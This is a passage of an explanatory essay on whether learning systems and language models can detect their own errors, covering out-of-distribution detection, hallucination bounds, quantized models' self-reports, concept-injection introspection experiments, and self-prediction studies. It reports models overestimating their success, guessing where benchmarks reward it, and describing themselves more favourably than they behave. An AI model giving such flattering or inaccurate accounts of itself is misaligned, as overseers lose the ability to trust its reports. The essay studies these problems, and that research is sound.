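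The alternating coin's tosses are not independent, so it does not meet Berk's condition, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. Half the tosses are heads, so the best description a learner that ignores order can give is a fair coin.

Berk's result also doesn't imply that the learner becomes less confident when all its hypotheses are bad. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a learner that considers only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. If the real coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 1,000 tosses produce 505 heads and 495 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the learner will favour the 80% coin by about a million to one.

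Unlike the other learner, this one has a way to discover its error. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, predictions based on that rate would lose about 0.72 bits a toss on average. On these results they lose about 1.3. By comparing the two figures, a learner would find that its best hypothesis was doing much worse than it should. So a learner can sometimes detect a misspecified model from its prediction errors alone, but not when what the model leaves out has no effect on its expected prediction loss.

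Later work has refined Berk's result. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that belief concentrates on the closest hypothesis only under further assumptions. The learner may also influence what it observes. A shopkeeper with a wrong theory of her customers uses it to set her prices, and sees only how people respond to those prices. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the beliefs of such a learner move towards the hypotheses that best fit the consequences of its past actions, whether or not its behaviour ever settles down.

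### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

A system might not need to identify what it is missing if it could detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The system trains only on familiar examples, then has to flag the foreign ones in a mixture of both. The usual score is the chance that it rates a random foreign input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

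A system that flags only the inputs it finds hard to classify can miss unfamiliar ones, because, Li and colleagues argue, these are two different kinds of uncertainty. A photograph of a cat and a dog together is hard to label even if both animals are familiar, while a network that was never trained on aeroplanes may confidently classify one as a cat. They tested 14 image classifiers with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A method that compares a picture's internal features with those of the training pictures scored 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

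Another approach is to add "anything else" as a possible answer. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the classes it was trained to recognise.

Generative models can rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones, although they seem better suited to the task because they learn how likely each possible picture is instead of how to label it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed them photographs of house numbers. One would expect the house numbers to get a low likelihood, but the models rated them as more likely than the kind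 of pictures they had trained on.

A biased coin suggests how this could happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but you would never see it because almost every real sequence contains roughly 100 tails. A detector that flagged only unlikely sequences would treat 1,000 heads as the most normal result. Pictures of house numbers might pass in the same way, since they are plainer than photographs of animals. Other proposed causes are the design of the models and the complexity of the pictures, and *Resultant* (2024) describes the question as unresolved.

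Researchers have since found many partial remedies. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones, which is odd if detection depends on knowing the familiar data well. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) got likelihood to work about as well as the best methods by applying it to the features that another, already trained network extracts from a picture, instead of to the pixels (*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*). This partly moves the problem to the other network, because the result then depends on which features that network learned to extract.

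Miani's method tests whether the training data settle a network's answer to a new picture. It changes the network's weights while preserving its answers on the training examples, then checks whether its answer to the new picture changes. Similarly, many different curves can pass through the same few dots on a graph, and they disagree most where there are no dots. The thesis reports state-of-the-art results for large networks. But the method can only compare alternatives that the network can represent. It would not help the coin learner, because every hypothesis to which that learner still assigns non-negligible probability is a roughly fair coin with independent tosses.

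*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise from pictures. Bad restoration can be a sign that a picture is unfamiliar, but this test can also fail. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers close to either 0 or 10. With enough noise, the model can't tell which it started from, so its best guess is 5. It will then restore an unfamiliar input of 5 perfectly and get the familiar ones wrong by about 5. DUO therefore combines this test with a measure of how strongly the network's inner layers react to small changes in the picture. The table compares DUO with two other ways of using diffusion models.

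| Training pictures | Foreign pictures | Likelihood alone | DiffPath | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.545 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.636 | 0.328 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.484 | 0.887 | 0.544 |

DUO has the best average score over the 12 dataset pairs that Javid and colleagues tested, at 0.897 compared with 0.838 for the strongest earlier method. It can nearly always pick out house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, a task the models of 2018 failed. But it does little better than guessing at picking out faces when the model was trained on CIFAR-100, which contains a hundred kinds of object. DiffPath does well on that pair but much worse than guessing on another. An engineer who didn't know which unfamiliar pictures to expect could not tell from the familiar ones how well either method would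 work.

### When detection is impossible

The uneven results may reflect a limit on what can be learned, as well as the immaturity of the field. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that under some conditions no method can learn the task. They call a task learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best possible performance, whichever of the allowed sources of familiar and foreign examples it faces.

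One obstacle is that familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose a tenth of familiar pictures and a tenth of foreign ones are identical grey blurs. The system should accept blurs if foreign pictures are rare and reject them if they are common. But it trains only on familiar pictures, so it can't learn how common foreign ones will be, however much it trains. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility result to the score used in the table above, which doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are.

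A system may be unable to learn to detect foreign inputs even if they never coincide with familiar ones. Say a learner has seen temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, and the next reading is 2.5. Any reading between 1 and 3 might be normal, or 2.5 might appear only when the thermometer is broken. Further readings make the gaps smaller but never remove them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable in this setting for systems whose possible rules are limited in the way that normally makes learning possible, provided that any given input is rejected by at least one rule and that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected networks, detection becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the guarantee is of little practical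 use.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result by showing that detection can remain unlearnable even for a system that may use any rule and need not say in advance how many examples it will require. But they also found assumptions that make detection learnable, such as that foreign inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. If the learner knew that no foreign reading ever came within 0.6 degrees of a normal one, it could safely accept 2.5, which is only half a degree from 2.

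Real data may often have such a gap, which would explain why detectors work as well as they do. House numbers, for example, look very different from animals. But the size of the gap depends on inputs the system has never seen, so the system cannot learn it from familiar examples. Somebody has to supply an assumption about the gap, and if that assumption is false, the system will accept foreign inputs with no sign that anything is wrong. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

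### Confident mistakes

A system can also fail on inputs its designers would consider ordinary. Suppose all the dogs in a training set are dark and most of the cats are light. A classifier could then do very well by using fur colour. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats, and lists biased training data among the causes of such errors.

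*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls these errors unknown unknowns, to distinguish them from mistakes the classifier makes with low confidence. Of the earlier examples, they resemble the mistake of the physicist of 1910 more than the ignorance of the Alexandrian, since the classifier has the categories "cat" and "dog" and gives the wrong answer. Its confidence scores don't help find these errors. Testing it on pictures held back from the same collection doesn't help either, because those pictures include no light dogs.

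People outside the system can find such errors because they know things that the training set left out. In 2015 Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost turned the search into a game in which people tried to find examples that a classifier would get confidently wrong. The errors they found had patterns. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a later method by Colin Vandenhof, in which a program first approximates the classifier with rules that people can read. Most people shown a rule like "if it has light fur, it is a cat" could think of a counterexample, such as a golden retriever.

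Checking pictures one at a time takes a lot of human effort, so *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes an algorithm that chooses which pictures a person should label next. It tries pictures from each of several groups, then picks more from the groups where the person's labels have revealed more confident mistakes.

Early methods of this kind rewarded finding mistakes that could have happened by chance, a flaw criticised in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021). A classifier that is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions should get about ten of them wrong, so finding ten errors shows only that its confidence was justified. If 30 are wrong, it has made three times as many errors as expected. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a measure based on this ratio.

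### Facts seen only once

Researchers can estimate how often a language model will be wrong about some kinds of fact without finding any of its errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applied the Good–Turing estimate to this problem. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Birthdays are the standard example. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or career, so a model can give it reliably only if the date appeared in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about birthdays at least about 20% of the time. This is because the share of birthdays that appear once indicates how often the model will be asked for one that never appeared. The errors need not involve the birthdays that appeared once, since the model may have memorised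 those.

The theorem itself subtracts several terms from this figure. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that contain a fact seen only once, N is the number of examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. *Innovation* (2026) points out a different weakness in the earlier theorem, which guarantees nothing when the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen facts, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those facts are.

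The bound applies only when the correct answers are arbitrary, with no pattern connecting one to another, so it doesn't cover arithmetic. The analysis also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though errors would presumably make things worse. Finally, the language model has to be calibrated, which means roughly that the probabilities it gives match how often things occur in the text. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

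Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will tend to be calibrated because its training rewards accurate probabilities. If people in the text usually state a birthday instead of admitting they don't know it, the model will usually state one too. It could avoid every error by always saying "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly.

The bound therefore does not show that every language model must invent facts. Developers train a base model further before releasing it, and could reward it for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think developers often reward guessing instead, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say,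 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only above that level of confidence.

### Trained and evolved neglect

Training shapes a network much as natural selection shaped the frog's eyes, because it strengthens a feature only if the feature improves the network's score. If every dog in a classifier's training data is dark, learning to distinguish light dogs from cats does not improve its score, just as distinguishing flies from hooks gave the frog no advantage.

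But Bakker's explanation that animals get no warning of such gaps because it would use too many of their resources only partly applies to classifiers. A classifier may lack a warning that would take almost no computing power, because no example in its training rewarded it. Its designers could have rewarded it, as Kalai and colleagues propose doing by giving points for "I don't know", whereas nobody chose what would count as success for the frog.

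A machine is also much easier to examine than an animal. An engineer who still has the training data can search it for light-coloured dogs or count how many birthdays appear only once, whereas nobody can recover every fly that a frog's ancestors chased. She can also copy the network, change a single weight in one copy, and give both copies the same picture. She can even find differences that the network registers but does not use. Li and colleagues did this by training a simple program on networks' internal features, using labelled examples of familiar and foreign pictures. The program separated the two groups better than any standard detector, though not perfectly.

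A developer can often repair a gap once she finds it. *Illuminating Blind Spots* reports that retraining a language model on newly generated examples reduced the number of mistakes it made with high confidence. Retraining is also faster than evolution, which would need many generations to make a population of frogs wary of hooks. But retraining can have side effects. When Li and colleagues taught a network to be unsure about a large collection of unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

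All of this makes trained neglect easier to correct than evolved neglect, if someone suspects where to look. Anyone with access to a large network's weights can inspect them, but there are billions, and few mean anything to a reader. An engineer would think of searching for light dogs because she has seen some. But if she shared the coin learner's assumption that tosses are independent, she could check every line and all the arithmetic in its program and still approve it.

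## Can a language model tell what is wrong or missing in itself?

An engineer who cannot make sense of a network's weights might try asking the network. A language model will answer questions about itself fluently, but it could give a convincing account without using any information about itself, because its training data includes a great deal of people's writing about their own thoughts, doubts and mistakes. To test whether a model's answers reflect its actual state, researchers change something inside it, or measure how it behaves, and check whether the answers match.

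### Rounding the weights

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) borrowed the idea of testing a patient against a known deficit. They degraded four language models and asked each one whether anything had happened to it.

They did this by quantization, which means storing a network's weights less precisely. Each weight in these models normally takes up 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 different values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so many slightly different weights become identical. Developers often quantize models to save memory.

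The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The number before the "B" is roughly how many billions of weights each has. Izawa and colleagues made 8-bit and 4-bit copies by three methods. The simplest rounds every weight to the nearest available value. The other two, GPTQ and AWQ, use samples of text to choose values that change the model's output less.

Each copy then answered three questions: whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they had 16, 8 or 4 bits. A model's answer can depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options, so each question had 240 versions, and each copy answered every version three times. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

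The models' answers did not reflect how much quantization had damaged them. The 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did, and even the originals could not reliably identify themselves. The 4-bit copies of Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but those of Llama and the larger Qwen answered almost as the originals did, and the results varied a lot with the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues suspect that where answers did shift, the cause was generally poor performance and not the model recognising its condition.

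Often there was very little damage to recognise. Except in one copy of Gemma, which lost about 19 points, 8-bit storage changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.4 points. A person would probably also miss such a slight decline in their eyesight. But simple rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8, and the 4-bit copies of that model still reported quantization about as often, on average, as the original.

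LM, the paralysed woman, recovered her awareness by watching herself on film. Izawa and colleagues tried something similar by showing each copy one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking about its condition, but this brought no consistent improvement. The film showed LM an arm that did not move, whereas the text a quantized model produces usually looks normal.

### A signal that nothing reads

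The models might have failed because they had no information about the rounding, or because they had it and did not use it. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues gave the same 3,000 prompts to each original model and to 8-bit and 4-bit copies of it made with GPTQ. They recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Then they trained a linear classifier, which decides from a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which of the three versions had produced them.

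All three versions are identical before the first layer with rounded (quantized) weights, so the classifier did no better than chance (33%) up to that point. Immediately after that layer, it was right almost every time on prompts it had not trained on. Its accuracy stayed near 100% through the middle layers and above 80% to the end.

The three versions were much harder to tell apart by their writing. Izawa and colleagues had the original model read answers written by each version, and trained another classifier on its activations as it read. That classifier was right just under 40% of the time. With Gemma, the classifier recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers, 37% of the 16-bit answers and 30% of the 8-bit ones.

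So the quantized models contained a clear signal of their condition, but it did not affect their reports. This fault might be repaired by connecting the existing signal to the reports. The trigram model lacked the necessary information altogether, and no amount of training could have made it use a word that never reached it.

The classifier learned from labelled activations of all three versions, whereas each version has only its own. A quantized model has no record of its activations at full precision, so it lacks the expectation that Michel and colleagues think a patient needs to notice a loss. Izawa and colleagues suggest supplying one by having a model memorise the pattern of its undamaged state and report any departure from it.

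### Teaching a model to report its condition

Training can help a model recognise damage, at least of familiar kinds. Izawa and colleagues first trained the original models to recognise quantization from text. After 42,000 examples, accuracy at judging a single answer had risen only from about 33% to between 35% and 39%. When the models saw answers from all three versions side by side and had to pick out, say, the 4-bit one, accuracy rose to just over 60%. Nearly all of this gain came from the 4-bit answers, which the models identified more than 85% of the time, while accuracy on the other two versions stayed below 50%.

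Reading the activations worked much better. Izawa and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attached the same one to the original model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies. All three received the same words but had to give different answers about their precision, so the adapter could succeed only by using their internal states. Within 600 training steps, it answered correctly more than 90% of the time on wordings it had never seen, and it eventually reached 100%. When the researchers repeated the training with three identical copies of the original, the adapter never beat chance, as expected.

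Then they attached it to copies made by the other rounding methods. The 8-bit copies all answered "16-bit". Accuracy fell sharply even on GPTQ copies when GPTQ had rounded the weights in groups of a different size. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. After training, the undamaged originals also answered yes more often when asked whether they had been modified.

The adapter had learned which label went with which pattern. Similarly, a student who learned to recognise measles and chickenpox from photographs, without learning what an illness is, might call a patient with scarlet fever healthy.

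The questions about modification and quantization test whether a model can detect the existence of damage. The question about precision tests whether it can identify the content of the damage, though it offers only three possible answers. None of the questions tests whether it can locate the damage. The untrained models failed at both detection and identification. The trained models could identify familiar damage but failed to detect unfamiliar damage, the reverse of Villard's position when he detected gamma rays without knowing what they were. The trained models' success was not detection from inside, because people who knew the right answers had supplied thousands of them.

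Larger models might do better, as might models allowed to reason before answering, and quantization is only one way to damage a network.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, got a more positive result by adding something to a model instead of degrading it. The experiments in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, start by isolating a concept:

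1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Subtract its average activations when the prompt names other things. What remains is roughly the model's representation of bread.
3. Add this pattern to the model's activations while it answers a different question.

Researchers also tested whether the model detected an injected thought. They told it in the prompt that they could inject thoughts into its network. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out what was happening from its own words. In one trial that failed this rule, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and changed its answer only after writing "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and remarking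 that this was odd.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the nine released Claude models, including Opus 4.1, gave a false alarm. If the trials were independent, each model's true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

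When Lindsey planted concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, the model did not say yes more often. This suggests that the planted pattern had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. In another version, the prompt invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could talk about a planted concept such as bread without claiming to detect it. It still reported detecting the planted concept in 18% of 50 trials.

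In one failure, with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." As with the students who named Tide, the explanation left out an influence that was visible in the answer.

The successes also relied on help from the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes 20% of the time with nothing planted and 42% of the time with a concept planted. Only two of its 50 answers with a concept planted suggested that it had identified the concept. The model is therefore much worse at both detecting a planted concept and identifying it when nobody has told it what to look for. The absence of false alarms also seems to depend on the wording of the question.

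### Borrowed intentions

Another experiment tested whether a model checks its own earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, then wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident.

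The model was more likely to accept the word as its own if Lindsey had planted the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread, much as Johansson's participants explained choices they had not made. Planting an unrelated concept, or planting bread after the answer, did not have the same effect. So whether the model accepted the word depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, and somebody who could alter those activations could mislead it.

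Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The model must also represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. A model with a planted impulse to say "love" might not meet this last requirement, since it could complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" without recognising anything about itself.

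The planting experiments are good evidence for the first three. Lindsey accepts that they support the fourth only indirectly, and that the mechanism could be something quite simple, such as a detector for activations that do not fit the context. Other details in the model's reports, such as a planted thought feeling "intense", may be invented.

### Knowing without looking

A model can correctly report whether it knows something without examining its knowledge. Lindsey describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues traced how a model distinguished names it had information about from names it did not. The part of the network that classified names as known or unknown appeared to work separately from the part that retrieved the facts.

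A librarian could work like this, judging whether the library has a book by whether the title sounds familiar, without going to the shelf. She would usually be right, because she has seen the titles of most of the books there. But she would also say yes to a book the library had never owned if she knew its title from a newspaper, and she wouldn't discover the mistake because she hadn't looked.

If a model judges its knowledge in this way, it can identify many things it doesn't know but still fail when a name is familiar and the facts are missing. This fits quite well with Bakker's view of self-knowledge as a shortcut that works in ordinary cases and gives no warning outside them. As with the dolphin, a correct "I don't know" does not show whether the model examined its own state.

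### Predicting success

Anyone can check some of an agent's claims about itself, such as whether it can solve a given problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and later had them attempt the tasks.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

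In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models would become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar if its program worked or lose a dollar if it did not. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The researchers told the model the result of each attempt and instructed it to take its past failures into account.

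GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made almost no money. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Being selective was profitable because its first estimates were already informative enough. For example, suppose a model ranks 100 contracts by its estimated chance of success, and 35 of the top 50 are solvable. If it accepts all 100, it breaks even, but if it accepts only the top 50, it makes $20.

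The models acted sensibly on their own estimates, generally accepting a contract when their stated chance of success was above a consistent threshold, but the estimates were wrong. All of the models still predicted success more than half the time after a run of contracts in which they could not do about half the tasks.

Sonnet 3.5's caution is a modest example of detecting that something is wrong without finding where. Like the proofreader, the model could act on its record of past mistakes without knowing which of its new estimates were wrong. But it had outside feedback and a hint about how to use it.

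We can also learn less about self-knowledge from the contract experiment than it seems. To make the tasks comparable, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model they had tested could solve and tasks that every one had failed, with small changes for two later models. A model could therefore have earned the maximum profit with only a good general sense of which programming tasks are difficult.

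Working on a problem did not reliably improve the estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models attempted 499 longer software repairs, taking up to 70 actions on each and estimating their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

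Barkan and colleagues had no human results to compare with the models' results on these tasks, and many programmers also underestimate how long their work will take. In the first two experiments, they also had to prevent the models from reasoning privately, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

### Descriptions that fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether language models' descriptions of their own behaviour are specific to each model. A description can be accurate and still contain no information about the particular model if it would fit most models equally well, as a horoscope fits most people.

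Blandfort and Pawar used nine sets of tests, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one, a model answered exam questions, and a user then insisted that its correct answers were wrong. They measured how often the model gave in for each academic subject, and asked it to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship.

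The study covered nine models. It ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in all. Each answered the same questions about itself and about "capable AI agents in general", so that the two descriptions could be compared.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
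|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models were given only a description of the situation, their self-reports were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way to a user on any subject, but it did. Showing models the exact questions helped, but asking them about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about themselves. Similarly, outsiders could guess what Nisbett and Bellows's students would say about themselves.

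The table's last column slightly exaggerates the point, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the random error in each. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar do not consider this very small difference reliable evidence of self-knowledge.

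The models may have done poorly on exam subjects because they behave alike, which leaves each model little to know about itself in particular. Only about 4% of the measurable variation in which subjects they find hard was specific to the model. Similarity is a less likely explanation for their poor results on some tests of tool use, where the figure was about 97%. Those tests are harder to interpret, because they compared as few as seven situations and a model was given only the start of what could become a long interaction.

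Giving a model a record of its own behavior did not help it more than it helped others. When models saw how they had behaved in other situations, their predictions reached 0.19, while those of a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. These answers could reflect ignorance or a trained reluctance to admit to bad behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar could not completely separate the two.

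They also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so each model was partly describing what it had been like before. A person who learns that she interrupts people in a third of her conversations might similarly start interrupting less, making the figure out of date.

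In these tests, a model has to predict where and how often it will go wrong, which is closest to the grade of location. The models do this about as well as someone who has read widely about AI but has no experience with these particular models.

### Present states and general tendencies

The results can be read in two ways. Language models may have some real self-knowledge that is narrow and needs training to be useful, or they may have learned how people talk about AI and apply that to themselves.

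The second reading cannot explain how a model names a planted concept, because general talk about AI would not lead it to say "amphitheaters" only in the trial where somebody had planted that concept. But the second reading explains the results of Blandfort and Pawar very well, and it could explain much of what Barkan and colleagues found.

The two readings may apply to different things. A planted concept is part of the model's activations when it answers. The model's tendency to give in to users is a pattern across thousands of possible conversations and, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, may not be represented in any single one. Similarly, people can say what they are thinking about now far more reliably than how often they interrupt.

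This cannot be the whole explanation, because quantization also affects a model's activations every time it answers, and the models could not report it. The most likely difference is that a model has already learned to put a concept such as bread into words, since it has to write about bread whenever someone mentions it. Ordinary training would not have taught it to connect the effects of rounding to the word "quantized". Lindsey found some support for this when he planted random patterns instead of concepts. The patterns had to be much stronger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

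Lindsey describes a dispute that makes it harder to credit models with special access to themselves. One team found that a model trained to predict its own answers predicted them better than a different model trained on the same answers. Another team replied that models predict each other well when they are similar, and that a model is most similar to itself. Similarly, a twin might predict your choices better than a stranger without having any access to your mind.

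### No missing concepts

None of these experiments tests a model that lacks a concept altogether. The quantized models could write about quantization, and every concept Lindsey planted came from a word the model could already use. Barkan and colleagues asked about programming tasks, and Blandfort and Pawar about things like lying, both familiar subjects to a language model. In each case the question also told the model what to consider. The models therefore resemble the man who called scissors a white coat more than they resemble the Alexandrian.

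Lindsey's random patterns come closest to a missing concept, though a meaningless pattern is not the same thing. As far as anyone knows, these patterns do not correspond to a word. In the few trials where the model reported one, it gave names such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible connection between them. It may have detected that something was there and then guessed what it was, but the prompt had already suggested that something might be there.

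A better test would be to train a model only on text written before 1895, before anyone had discovered X-rays or radioactivity. Researchers could ask it what can pass through a sealed stone chamber, and compare its confidence in that answer with its confidence on questions that the science of the time could answer. They could also train a classifier on its activations to look for a difference that its answers do not show. If they found one, the model would contain a sign of its ignorance that it did not use. If they did not, the model might be as unable to detect its ignorance as the Alexandrian, or the researchers might have looked for the wrong sign.
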